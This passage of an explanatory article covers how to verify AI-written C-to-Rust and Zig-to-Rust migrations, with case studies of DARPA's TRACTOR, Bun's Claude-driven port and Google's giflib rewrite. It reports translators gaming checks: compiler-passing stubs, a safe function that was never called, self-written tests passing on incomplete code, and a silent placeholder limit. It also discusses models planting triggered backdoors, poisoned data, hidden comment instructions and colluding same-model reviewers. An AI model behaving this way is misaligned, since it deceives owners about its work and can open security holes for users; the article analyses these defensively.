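# Verifying that AI code migration preserves security properties without trusting the model

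## What a migration must preserve and how it can be checked

Code migration means rewriting an existing program (the *source*) in another programming language to produce a new one (the *target*). Much current work migrates C to Rust to improve security. Large language models now write targets of a hundred thousand lines or more, too much for the program's owner to read line by line. The owner needs other evidence that the target does what the source did, and in particular that it has not lost a protection or gained a vulnerability.

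C dates from the 1970s and is used in systems including smartphones and space vehicles (DARPA, 2024). C programmers manage memory by hand. The program requests a block of memory, writes to it through pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and later releases it. C does not stop the program from writing past the end of the block (a buffer overflow) or using the block after releasing it (a use after free). Either error can let an attacker read secrets or take control of the program. A language is memory-safe if it rules out such errors. Wallach attributes roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory-safety flaws in C and C++ (*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, keynote at the NDSS security conference, 2026).

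Rust prevents these errors mostly at compile time. Every value has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program in which a reference could outlive the value it refers to. Rust checks array bounds while the program runs. It is about as fast as C, which matters for operating systems and embedded devices. Rust also allows marked sections of *unsafe Rust*, in which the compiler does not enforce memory safety. Rust code needs these sections to exchange pointers with C code, but a translator can also misuse them. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) ran C2Rust, a tool that converts C construct by construct, on a large benchmark. The code it produced was 70% unsafe, and such code keeps most of the risk of the original C.

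Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe how their group at Intel used a language model to translate a command-line program built on libgit2, a library version of the version-control system Git. The 112,000 lines of C contained about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables, which cost an average of 55 cents each to translate, or about $2,500 in total and two cents a line. The translated program compiled without any unsafe code but crashed when anyone ran `git blame`. Repairs took another $6.50 and eight hours of human work, after which that command and an official benchmark script ran. If the industry estimate is anywhere near right, the cost of writing the new code has fallen by a factor of tens of thousands, but the cost of establishing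 that it is correct has not fallen nearly as much. Wallach writes that "evidence of code equivalence is harder still" than translation.

Wallach manages the largest public effort in this area, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the programme aims to automatically produce translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's. DARPA announced it in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries of small test programs and three larger projects, the largest a modified libgit2 of about 100,000 lines. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' pass rates on the first battery averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%. On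 80 projects from the second battery, the Intel tool, using its better model, produced translations that passed all their tests for 75. These are only test results, and Okhravi and colleagues state that they do not claim logical equivalence. One team aims to go beyond testing. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* pairs AI rewriting with a checker based on a formal description of LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust shares with the C compiler Clang.

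### Why the model is not trusted

A model can make mistakes when it translates code. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the published output of eleven AI translators and the original C code on the same generated inputs, and found 160 defects in 126 translations. All eleven systems had released defective code. In one library, a function that should append the first *n* bytes of a text ignored *n* and appended the whole text. Other mistakes come from library functions that are similar in the two languages but behave differently. The C function `fputs` stops at the first zero byte, while its natural Rust counterpart, `write_all`, writes everything. *ORBIT* failed part of one test program because of this difference.

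A model can also satisfy the check without doing the task. The compiler was the only check on the libgit2 translation, and several file-system functions passed it with only placeholder bodies. Tests written by the model help little. When Farrukh and colleagues had an agent translate a 1,212-line C program from a single prompt, the result built and passed its tests although only 64% of the functions were fully translated. The agent had written 12 tests, compared with about 450 test cases in the C project, and several of the 12 passed only because they exercised incomplete code. Okhravi and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one team's tool produced a function in safe Rust, the programme's goal, alongside an unsafe wrapper that did all the work and never called the safe function.

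The remaining possibility is a planted change, a difference deliberately put into the target that takes effect only under a chosen condition, its *trigger*. An attacker might have poisoned the model's training data or hidden instructions in the source code's comments, or training might have unintentionally left the model with a tendency to plant such changes. Planted changes are harder to detect than honest mistakes. Ordinary tests run into many mistakes because these are spread across the input space, but a planted change can have a trigger that no ordinary test contains.

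The model's own report does not help distinguish a faithful translation from an unfaithful one, because a model that left stubs behind, misread a library function or planted a backdoor may also report a faithful translation. The report is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the target were wrong. The owner therefore has to check the target itself, using methods that would work no matter who or what wrote it.

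### A password program

A very short program in Wallach's keynote shows why "the same behaviour" is the wrong thing to check for. The C version takes a password as its command-line argument and copies it into `buff`, an eight-byte array. If `buff` matches the correct password, `s3cr8tpw`, the program changes the variable `success` from 0 to 1. It then prints "Welcome!" if `success` is anything other than 0.

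The copying function, `strcpy`, does not check the size of the array. If the compiler has placed `success` directly after `buff` in memory, `strcpy` writes the ninth character of a long argument into `success`. The value of `success` is then no longer 0, so the program lets in a user who does not know the password.

Google's Gemini model translated this into Rust. Its version keeps the argument in a string that is as long as it needs to be, compares it with the password and prints the greeting on a match. There is no flag left to overwrite. Wallach's verdict is that the model did the job perfectly, and nobody would want the hole back. Still, the two programs differ in more than one place:

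| Argument | C source | Rust target | Does the C standard define the C run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usually crashes | Exits quietly | No |
| Up to seven bytes, valid Unicode | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | Yes |
| Up to seven bytes, invalid Unicode | Prints nothing | Stops with an error | Yes |
| `s3cr8tpw` | Prints "Welcome!" in practice | Prints "Welcome!" | No |
| A wrong password of nine bytes or more | May print "Welcome!" | Prints nothing, if valid Unicode | No |

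In the fourth row, the correct password also overflows the array, because a C string ends with a zero byte and the password therefore occupies nine bytes. With the memory layout above this does no harm, since the extra byte is a zero and `success` was already 0, but under the C standard it is the same kind of error as the attack. The third row shows a small but real flaw in the translation. Rust's standard function for reading arguments halts the program on text that is not valid Unicode, while the C program handles such text. Hassnain found nine translations by one system that crashed on such text or on missing input, and counted them as defects even though the system had marked them correct.

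A migration must be allowed to remove some of the source program's behaviours, but not to add new ones. If the target had to behave identically, it would have to reproduce any vulnerability in the source that lets an attacker in.

### Equivalence, refinement and undefined behaviour

A *behaviour* is what an observer can record of one run: the inputs, the outputs, the calls to the outside world and how the run ends. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, represent a behaviour as a trace, which is a list of interactions followed by the final value. Each interaction consists of an operation, its argument and the response. The trace omits internal steps, such as changes to local variables. Beh(*P*) is the set of all traces that program *P* can produce, over all possible responses from its environment.

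Source and target are *equivalent* if they have the same behaviours on every allowed input:

Beh(target) = Beh(source)

The target *refines* the source if every behaviour of the target is one that the source allows:

Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source)

The difference matters even for programs without errors, because C leaves some behavior unspecified. If a C program calls `f(a(), b())`, where `a` prints "A" and `b` prints "B", the compiler may run the two calls in either order, so the source allows both "AB" and "BA". Rust evaluates arguments from left to right, so the target can only print "AB". The two programs are not equivalent, but the target refines the source because the source allows everything the target can print.

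The C standard also permits any outcome for some operations, which is called *undefined behaviour*. Examples include writing past the end of an array and overflowing a signed integer. An `int` usually has 32 bits and a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Suppose a function returns whether `x + 1 > x` for an `int` `x`. At the maximum, a processor that simply adds will wrap round to −2,147,483,648, and the function will return false. An optimising compiler may instead assume that overflow never happens, so `x + 1` is always larger, and replace the comparison with true. Both results conform to the standard. Real programs contain safety checks of this form to catch lengths that have grown too large, and compilers have deleted them.

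In the formal definition, a run that reaches an undefined operation has every trace from that point on, a rule that Kim and colleagues adopt. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so a Rust translation of `x + 1` refines the C function whether it stops the program at the maximum, as in a debug build, or wraps round, as in a release build. Unsigned integers must wrap under the C standard. Hassnain found a defect in which a translated multiplication stopped the program where the unsigned original would have wrapped. Refinement also fails if unsafe Rust in the target reaches undefined behaviour on an input that the source handles properly, because the target then has every trace and the source does not.

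The C source of the password program has defined behaviour only for arguments of up to seven bytes, and it never prints "Welcome!" for those. Under the definition, a target that never prints "Welcome!" refines this source, and so does one that prints it for every argument of eight bytes or more. Somebody could therefore plant a backdoor in the longer arguments, and the target would still pass a proof of refinement. The remedy is to decide first what the program should do, for example by repairing the C so that the array has nine bytes and the program rejects passwords that don't fit. Refinement of the repaired source then requires the target to print "Welcome!" for the right password and no other.

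People who test translations follow different conventions for handling bugs and undefined behaviour in the original C. Hassnain counts a difference only on inputs where the C shows no sign of undefined behaviour, meaning that two compilers' error detectors find nothing and the output is the same at three optimisation levels. Okhravi and colleagues use the compiled program as their reference ("C means what LLVM does"), so a translation should reproduce even output that arises from undefined behaviour, as long as it is stable. Applied strictly, this rule would preserve the hole in the password program. In practice, the laboratory excludes test inputs with known undefined behaviour from its automatic scoring and examines them separately. It considers a silent change of behaviour the worst way to handle them. Schesch and Ernst tell their translation agent not to fix bugs in the C. They add that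 true correctness is unknowable because it depends on what the original programmers intended. That may be too pessimistic when a program's owner can still be asked, but it is true of a lot of old C.

### Properties of one run and properties that compare runs

An owner who cares about security usually wants particular guarantees to survive the migration. Many of them concern single runs: no run accesses memory that it should not, or no run deletes a file before a permission check has succeeded. One can write such a property as a set *G* of good traces. A program has the property if all its traces are in *G*. If the source has it and the target refines the source, then

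Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source) ⊆ *G*

and the target has it too. Nobody needs to prove the property again, or even to have thought of it when the migration took place.

The argument applies only to what the traces record. If the permission check is a call to an outside service, the trace shows the call and then the deletion. If the check is a comparison inside the program, the trace shows only the user's identity as an input and the deletion as an action, so the property has to be stated as "no deletion for a user without the right". Invalid memory access isn't recorded, but the definition covers it indirectly, because such an access is undefined behaviour and would give the target traces that a well-defined source lacks. The argument also requires the source to have the property. If the C code already skips a permission check, a target that skips it too still counts as a refinement.

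No single run can show that a program keeps a secret. Checking secrecy requires comparing runs that have the same public inputs but different secrets, to see whether an observer could tell them apart. Refinement does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose a server holds a secret bit, and the source leaves one bit of its reply unspecified. A translation that sets the unspecified bit to the secret bit is a valid refinement, but it leaks the secret. The same problem can arise in C, because the standard does not specify the contents of the padding bytes that a compiler inserts between the fields of a struct.

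| Secret bit | Replies the source allows | Reply of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In each row, the target does something the source allows, so it refines the source. The source has the same possible replies for both secrets, but the target sends the secret to anyone who asks. This leak is possible because the source allows more than one reply, and the secret determines which one the target sends. If the source allows exactly one trace for each input, a refining target must produce that trace, so secrecy with respect to the recorded outputs carries over. In either case, the guarantee does not cover *side channels*, which leak information through timing, memory access or power use, because the traces do not record them.

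### Checking each translation

One of the two ways to guarantee refinement is to prove in advance that the translator is correct for every program. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source allows. The proof took years of expert work, and it was possible because a compiler is an algorithm whose steps people can reason about. A language model can't be proved correct this way, because no one could state the translation procedure its weights implement, let alone verify it.

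The alternative is *translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in a 1998 paper of that name. It treats the translator as a black box and checks each translation separately. They developed it for a compiler from Signal, a language for control systems, to C. Their scheme needs a common mathematical framework for both languages, a definition of correct implementation as refinement in that framework, and a method for proving that a given target program meets that definition. Proving a translator correct in advance covers every later use, whereas validation must be repeated for each translation and can fail on a correct one if the method is too weak to confirm it. However, validation makes no assumptions about the translator. Even CompCert uses it in places. For example, an unverified program assigns variables to processor registers, and a verified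 checker inspects the assignment.

In a looser sense every check of a finished translation is translation validation. The usual methods differ in how many of the possible runs a pass covers. From weakest to strongest:

- In a review, a person or another model reads the target and gives an opinion. No run takes place, and the result is as good as the reader.
- A test suite runs the target on inputs for which somebody has written down the expected result. A pass covers those inputs, and only the outputs that the tests compare.
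- *Differential testing* runs source and target on the same inputs and compares the results. The source supplies the expected answers, so the tester only has to think of inputs.
- *Differential fuzzing* generates the inputs automatically, often by the million. It remains a sample: a fuzzer that guesses blindly at a billion inputs a second would need about 290 years on average to hit a trigger that consists of one particular 64-bit number.
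- *Symbolic execution* runs a program on variables that stand for many inputs at once and collects the conditions for each path through the code. A solver can then look for an input on which source and target differ, and it finds that 64-bit trigger easily if the path is among those explored; loops can make the number of paths unmanageable.
- *Bounded model checking* covers every execution up to a fixed number of loop turns or calls. It leaves open what happens on the next turn.
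- A refinement proof covers all inputs and executions of any length, and Kim and colleagues have produced such proofs for C programs that a language model had translated to Rust.

The order describes what each method can do when applied well, and Hassnain's results show how far practice can fall short. The eleven systems' own checks, which ranged from test suites to symbolic execution and model checking, had accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of these cases, the released check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that exposes the defect. One translated compression program had, according to its developers, passed a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters, but it gave the wrong output on an empty file. Of 34 systems in Hassnain's survey, only one had had its check tested on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain tested the new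 tests this way too, and they caught between 20% and 91% of the planted bugs, depending on the system, so the count of 160 is more likely too low than too high.

Proofs about programs of any size are long and tedious to write, and the obvious candidate for writing them is another language model. This is acceptable because finding a proof and checking one are separate jobs. In *proof assistants* such as Rocq and Lean, every proof ends up as a formal object, and a small component called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of the logic. The kernel applies the same checks regardless of where a proof came from, so a proof that passes is valid even if the model that wrote it planted bugs somewhere else. If the target contains a planted change that the source does not allow, the statement that the target refines the source is false, and a sound kernel will reject any attempted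 proof of it.

The owner instead has to trust the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must be right for the result to provide the intended guarantee. It contains the kernel, the mathematical description of how C and Rust programs behave, any compilers and libraries between the program in the proof and the program that runs, and the theorem statement itself. A model that may write the statement as well as the proof can prove something weaker than the owner wanted, such as refinement only for passwords of up to seven characters. Someone therefore has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the code it is about.

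## Bun: a test suite and AI reviewers as the check

In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, in charge. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs their packages, bundles their files and runs their tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner describes the port in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), and discloses there that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

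In Zig, as in C, programmers release memory by hand. Bun shares much of its memory with a JavaScript engine that releases it automatically, and mixing the two kept causing the kind of errors Rust is meant to prevent. The last Zig version alone fixed four use-after-free bugs. The source had 535,496 lines excluding comments, nearly five times as many as the libgit2 program that Intel's group translated. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for other fixes.

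### From porting guide to passing tests

Sumner wanted the Rust code to follow the Zig almost line by line, with any tidying left for later. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a porting guide. Memory ownership needed separate treatment, because Rust's compiler requires that information and Zig code does not record it. Claude instances traced every struct field through the program and proposed an owner for it, two more instances criticised each proposal, and the results went into a table that the translating instances could consult. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outsider's AI-assisted study of the project's public history, reports that the table had 2,253 rows. Its author has already retracted one claim, so the study's details call for some caution.

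After a trial on three files, Sumner started the translation of all 1,448. Within two minutes the instances were undoing one another's work with Git commands. He banned those commands, along with slow ones such as running the compiler, and spread 64 instances over four copies of the repository. At their peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Sumner also wanted the Rust code split into about 100 separately compiled packages, called crates. Untangling the circular dependencies between them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the instances fixed crate by crate. The program then crashed as soon as it started, and it needed more repairs before it could run its own test suite.

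In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On May 14 the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The libgit2 translation cost two cents a line, but the compiler was its only check. The cost of the Bun port includes the reviews and several days of fixing test failures.

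### What the tests and reviewers checked

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, as a user's program would, so the same tests work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a commentary on Sumner's post, calls this a crucial enabling factor. If the tests had been in Zig, they would have needed translating too, and a model that translates both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

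On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 comparisons between an actual and an expected result. That is a lot of evidence for a software project, though less than a reader might infer from the number of comparisons, because a comparison inside a loop counts every time it runs.

The other check was review by the same model. One Claude instance wrote each change, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Sumner says the roles were separated because whoever has just written code is inclined to accept it. The reviewers saw only the diff (the lines added and removed), not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

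One of the bugs they caught was in the code that starts other programs. Bun communicates with such a program through a pipe, and it asks libuv, a C library for input and output, to close the pipe when it is no longer needed. The translated code did the following:

1. It held the pipe in a `Box`, a Rust pointer that owns its memory and frees it when the variable goes out of scope.
2. It asked libuv to close the pipe. This request is asynchronous: libuv stored the pipe's address and returned at once, leaving the actual work for later.
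3. The variable went out of scope, so Rust freed the pipe.
4. On its next round of work, libuv used the stored address, which now pointed to freed memory.
5. libuv then called a function that Bun had supplied for cleaning up after the close, and this function freed the pipe a second time.

Zig frees nothing automatically, so leaving the freeing to the cleanup function is correct there. In Rust, the same lines free the memory twice, because Rust also frees it automatically, a feature that was a main reason for the port. The compiler accepted the code because it does not track an address once a C library holds it. A test could easily have passed too, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which tells Rust not to free the pipe, so only the cleanup function does.

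A reviewer can find this bug from the diff alone because the code is wrong whatever the source did. But the reviewer also needs the Zig source to notice that a well-formed function does something different from the one it replaces. Reviewers in the three-file trial did compare each Rust file with its Zig original, and michaellady found prompts from later stages that instructed a deciding instance to confirm only what it had verified against the Zig.

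Nobody has published how many bugs the reviewers missed, so their catch rate can't be calculated. Sumner shows three bugs they caught and says they caught many more. Planting known errors in the translation and counting how many the reviewers report would give an estimate of the rate, as it did for the tests in Hassnain's study.

### Stubs and a forgotten placeholder

When Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, Claude took the instruction literally and replaced functions that had compiler errors with stubs, placeholders like those in the libgit2 translation. It also began adding long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule: if a workaround needs a paragraph to justify it, reject it and fix the code. A few hours later, Claude had stopped adding the stubs and comments.

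The rule targets comments that excuse a stub, so it would not have caught a stub without one. The test suite gave better protection, because an empty function fails any test that depends on its result. But the suite protects only what the tests reach, and it missed one placeholder. Bun's module resolver, which finds the files that a program imports, keeps long file names in blocks of memory. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig code. Claude changed this to 64 and noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder until a later phase of the port. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. The suite still passed, and users with large projects ran into the limit.

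The smaller blocks also let programs reach an old error that the port had copied from the Zig code, an access one position past the end of a list. The Rust version crashed at that access. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version would have written past the end and possibly corrupted memory, because Bun's developers had compiled it without bounds checks on those systems.

### Errors found after the merge

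By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one, and his team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. He describes three besides the file-name limit:

| Code | Zig source | Rust target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion whose argument does some work | Always runs the argument | Drops the argument from release builds | Live reloading failed in some React projects |
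| Reading bytes in pairs | Ignores a leftover byte | Stops the program | Some UTF-16 text of odd length crashed Bun |
| Colour markers in a message | Converts the markers, then inserts the text | Inserts the text, then converts markers in all of it | A stray letter appeared after package names |

None of these three errors let an attacker into the system, but the same mistakes elsewhere could have. The dropped argument was a call that registered a file for reloading. If it had been the call that gives up a program's administrator rights, release builds would have kept those rights while debug builds behaved correctly. If a server read uploads as text, the second error could have let an attacker stop it by uploading a file with one byte too many.

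Rust's own guarantees cover most of the new code, but about 4% of it was in unsafe blocks in July. Schesch and Ernst measured 70% for C2Rust's output. Many of Bun's unsafe blocks exchange pointers with C and C++ libraries. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them.

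The 4% figure understates the risk, since unsafe code can make the safe code around it dangerous. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a case that a user reported in May. A type called `PathString` stored the address of some text without recording how long the text would exist. Without writing any unsafe code, a caller could free the text, ask for it again and receive a reference to freed memory. The compiler cannot catch this because it relies on false information from the unsafe block inside `PathString`. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, detected it. Bun's developers now run Miri on a growing part of the code.

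The port also produced errors that exist only in the compiled program. Rust requires that nothing else access a value while a mutable reference to it is in use, so the compiler may keep a copy of a field in a processor register instead of reading it from memory again. In Bun, a method can call JavaScript that changes or frees part of the same object through another pointer, and then continue with an outdated copy. michaellady reports that an audit during the port narrowed 277 suspicious places to 73 and proved, from the machine code, that 23 of those were errors. Finding them required a search for this particular kind of error. One could make the code for encrypted connections use freed memory. Before the merge, Bun's developers fixed 22 and changed the code generator to avoid the pattern in many other places. If the Zig code handled these cases correctly, the Rust code was not a refinement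 of it there.

Two days after the merge, Sumner committed fixes for 36 security problems that an attacker could reach, according to the changelog *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). The problems were in the package manager, the parsers, the HTTP code and the database drivers. It is unclear how many came from the port and how many from the Zig code. By michaellady's account, the same batch of work left out three automatically applied fixes because they were wrong. One of these introduced a use-after-free, and another did not close the intended hole.

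Bun's developers have since used a Claude-based tool to run 11 rounds of security review on the code. They also fuzz the parsers continuously. By July, the fuzzer had executed the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

Bun 1.4, the first release in Rust, came out on August 20. The *Bun v1.4.1* release notes (2026), from two weeks later, label at least eight of the fixed problems as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and on macOS some host names on private networks stopped working. Version 1.4 also contained many new features and an updated JavaScript engine, so the port did not cause all of these regressions.

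Another fix in the same notes corrects an insecure default in `fetch()`, the function programs use to request web pages. When Bun opens an encrypted connection, it checks that the server's certificate is for the right site. Before the fix, it took the site's name from the request's `Host` header if the program had set one, instead of from the address it was connecting to. Some proxies copy this header from their users' requests. An attacker who could intercept such a proxy's connections could put the name of their own site in the header and present that site's valid certificate, which Bun would accept. The notes do not list this as a regression, and it may well have come from the Zig version. If so, the port preserved the vulnerability, and no test comparing the new behaviour with the old would have detected it.

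The port also seems to have worked well for ordinary use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed." Prisma, a database company, reports a test that ran the same script on the last Zig release and the Rust version. The Zig release passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds and kept growing, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

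### How far passing the suite can be trusted

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects that the argument for the port contradicts itself. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite is good enough to approve a million lines of unreviewed code. His main point is partly right, but "unreviewed" is too strong. Sumner read much of the code next to the Zig version and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences, although no other person approved the merge.

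Years of testing had failed to catch the bugs left in the Zig code, so those bugs are little evidence of how well the suite catches new ones. The suite clearly caught a great many translation errors, as the 972 failing files show. But the instances then repaired the code until every test passed, so the errors that remained were ones the suite could not detect. The result is therefore strong evidence about behaviour that the tests exercise, but not about much else. Security depends heavily on untested behaviour, because attackers look for inputs that the developers did not think of.

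A second reviewer helps less than it appears to if both reviewers are the same model. Suppose each reviewer misses one bug in five. If their misses were independent, both would miss only one bug in 25. If they always miss the same bugs, one in five still gets through. Two Claude instances will be somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has measured where. A model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

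The problem is worse if the model plants changes deliberately. Every instance of the model shares the tendencies training left in it, so the reviewer may approve what the writer planted even though the two never communicate. Separate contexts offer some protection against instructions hidden in the source's comments, because a reviewer who sees only the diff does not read the source. This protection was weak for Bun because the port copied many of the Zig comments into the Rust code.

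The tests would do little to stop a planted change either. They were in the same repository as the code, and the Claude instances worked from their error messages. A model that can read the tests can choose a trigger that none of them contains. It can also pass them without writing correct code, for instance by recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer, or by changing the test. There is no evidence that Claude did any of this to Bun's suite. But the stubs show that it would meet a stated goal without doing the work behind it, as one TRACTOR team's tool did with its unused safe function.

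The usual defence against edited tests is to run an untouched copy that the agent has no permission to change, but someone still has to decide when to allow exceptions. One of Bun's tests fed the program 25,000 nested tables and expected an error because reading them would exhaust the memory set aside for function calls. The Rust version needed less of this memory and read the tables successfully, so the test failed even though the program had improved. michaellady found that the developers adjusted such tests in the last 48 hours before the merge, and takes this as a sign that they were fitting the suite to the new code. Sumner reports that they skipped or deleted none. Both can be true. This change was reasonable, but a person has to read each such change to know whether it is.

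The owner can hold back some of the tests to catch code that merely recognises them. Bun has about 4,200 test files, and its developers could have withheld a few hundred until the end. If the port had passed the visible files but failed many of the withheld ones, they would have known something was wrong. The withheld files must stay secret, because they become ordinary visible tests once an agent receives their error messages to make repairs. Bun's suite has also been public for years and the model may have seen it in training, so a truly secret set would need new tests.

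Withheld tests still would not reveal a planted change with a rare trigger, because the people writing them choose the same kinds of input as before. The developers still had a working Zig version, so they could have used differential testing, which compares how two versions behave on the same inputs. According to michaellady, the port's workflows never recorded the Zig build's behavior for such a comparison. Google made differential testing the main check when it replaced giflib, a C library for reading GIF images.

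## Google's giflib: differential fuzzing of old against new

giflib is a C library for reading and writing GIF images. Programs often use it on files from strangers, so an error in its memory handling can let an attacker in. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, had Google's Gemini model rewrite the library in Rust, and Google's production systems now run the new version. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, gives the main figures.

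The library has about 3,000 lines of C, less than 1% of the size of Bun. Its behavior is also easy to observe, because it takes in bytes and outputs pixels. The engineers could therefore run the C version on any file to get the expected pixels.

### Replacing the library without changing its callers

Kersting and Hils kept giflib's original function names and interface so that C programs could switch to the Rust version unchanged. The Rust code therefore had to exchange raw pointers with its callers, where the compiler cannot catch errors such as the double freeing of Bun's pipe. Gemini's drafts did not handle ownership and lifetimes reliably, especially at this boundary with C, and people had to correct them. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

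The engineers then compared the two versions and had Gemini repair the Rust code over several rounds. They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the resulting images matched bit for bit. They also ran a fuzzer for six days, completing 200 million iterations, or nearly 400 a second.

The comparison exposed two faults in the C original. One was an edge case in the code that decompresses the image data, and the other was a write past the end of a block of memory, which an earlier patch to giflib had introduced. The second fault involves the Graphic Control Extension, a small record in a GIF that holds settings such as how long to show a frame. The faulty function overwrites an existing record without checking how much memory the record has. Outside researchers later reported this fault, and it became CVE-2026-26740 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740*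 (2026) rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10. Google had already switched to Rust when the report came out, so it was not affected. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists the giflib versions in three Debian releases as vulnerable.

The Rust version is reportedly about as fast as the C one. Google used to decode images in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that limit the damage if an attacker takes over the decoder. It has removed the sandbox, which makes the slowest requests finish sooner. The engineers have released the code as giflib-rs.

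Removing the sandbox is reasonable if memory corruption is the only concern and the code at the C boundary is correct. But a sandbox restricts the decoder whatever the cause of its misbehaviour, including a change that a model planted, so an owner who does not trust the translator has a good reason to keep it.

### How the two programs run on the same input

Comparing two programs in different languages takes more work than comparing two versions of one program, because the languages store data differently. In 2024, Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, presented an early system for this, FLOURINE, which translates C and Go code to Rust and checks the result by fuzzing. One of their examples is a Go function called `add`, part of an algorithm for matching items in pairs. It takes a structure with several arrays and two numbers, and it changes the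 structure without returning anything. A test of its translation goes like this:

1. The fuzzer generates an input. In the example, the structure describes a problem of size 3, all its arrays contain zeros or "false", and the two numbers are 2 and 0.
2. The harness, the program that runs the test, converts the input for the other language. FLOURINE writes it out as JSON, a text format that most languages can read, and the Go side rebuilds its own structure from the text.
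3. The harness runs both functions.
4. It converts the Go result back to Rust and compares the two. Here the third entry of one array should have changed to "true" and everything else should be as before. FLOURINE compares the entire state, since a comparison of return values would find nothing to compare.
5. If the results agree, the fuzzer picks another input. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached something new, and makes its next inputs by altering those.

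In mathematical terms, let *p* be the source, *p′* the target, *M* the conversion from source states to target states and *M′* the conversion back. The translation is correct if

*p*(*s*) = *M′*(*p′*(*M*(*s*))) for every state *s*.

The fuzzer tests this equation one state at a time. It needs no existing test suite, which is a large advantage for old code without one.

Eniser and colleagues tried five models on 408 pieces of code from seven open-source projects. Depending on the model, between 21% and 47% of the translations succeeded, meaning they compiled and the fuzzer found no difference. The models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers also tried to repair failed translations. Showing a model an input on which its translation had failed worked less well than repeating the original request, although other researchers had found such counterexamples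 useful.

The conversions *M* and *M′* belong to the trusted computing base. If they drop a field, the comparison will miss errors in how the target computes it. JSON, for instance, has no standard way to write the floating-point value "not a number", so a careless conversion could turn two different results into the same text. The owner must also be careful about who writes the harness. A malicious model could get a bad translation accepted by leaving the relevant output out of the comparison, which is much easier than getting it past a good comparison. A harness is usually short enough to read, so the owner can check for such omissions.

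Step 5 matters because both decoders would reject almost all random inputs at the first check, leaving the rest of their code untested. A GIF file starts with the letters "GIF", which random bytes match about once in 17 million attempts. At Google's rate of nearly 400 attempts a second, a fuzzer using purely random bytes would produce one such file about every 12 hours. Testers usually avoid this by starting from real files and changing a few bytes at a time.

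Even that is too crude for some programs. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes tests of a compiler for the programming language Gleam, which can produce either Erlang or JavaScript. Almost any random change to a program's text makes it invalid, so a compiler rejects most of the results. The author therefore turned to structure-aware fuzzing, which generates programs as source code or syntax trees. The author had earlier spent $20 asking a language model for difficult cases, which turned up one bug.

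### When the C program has no right answer

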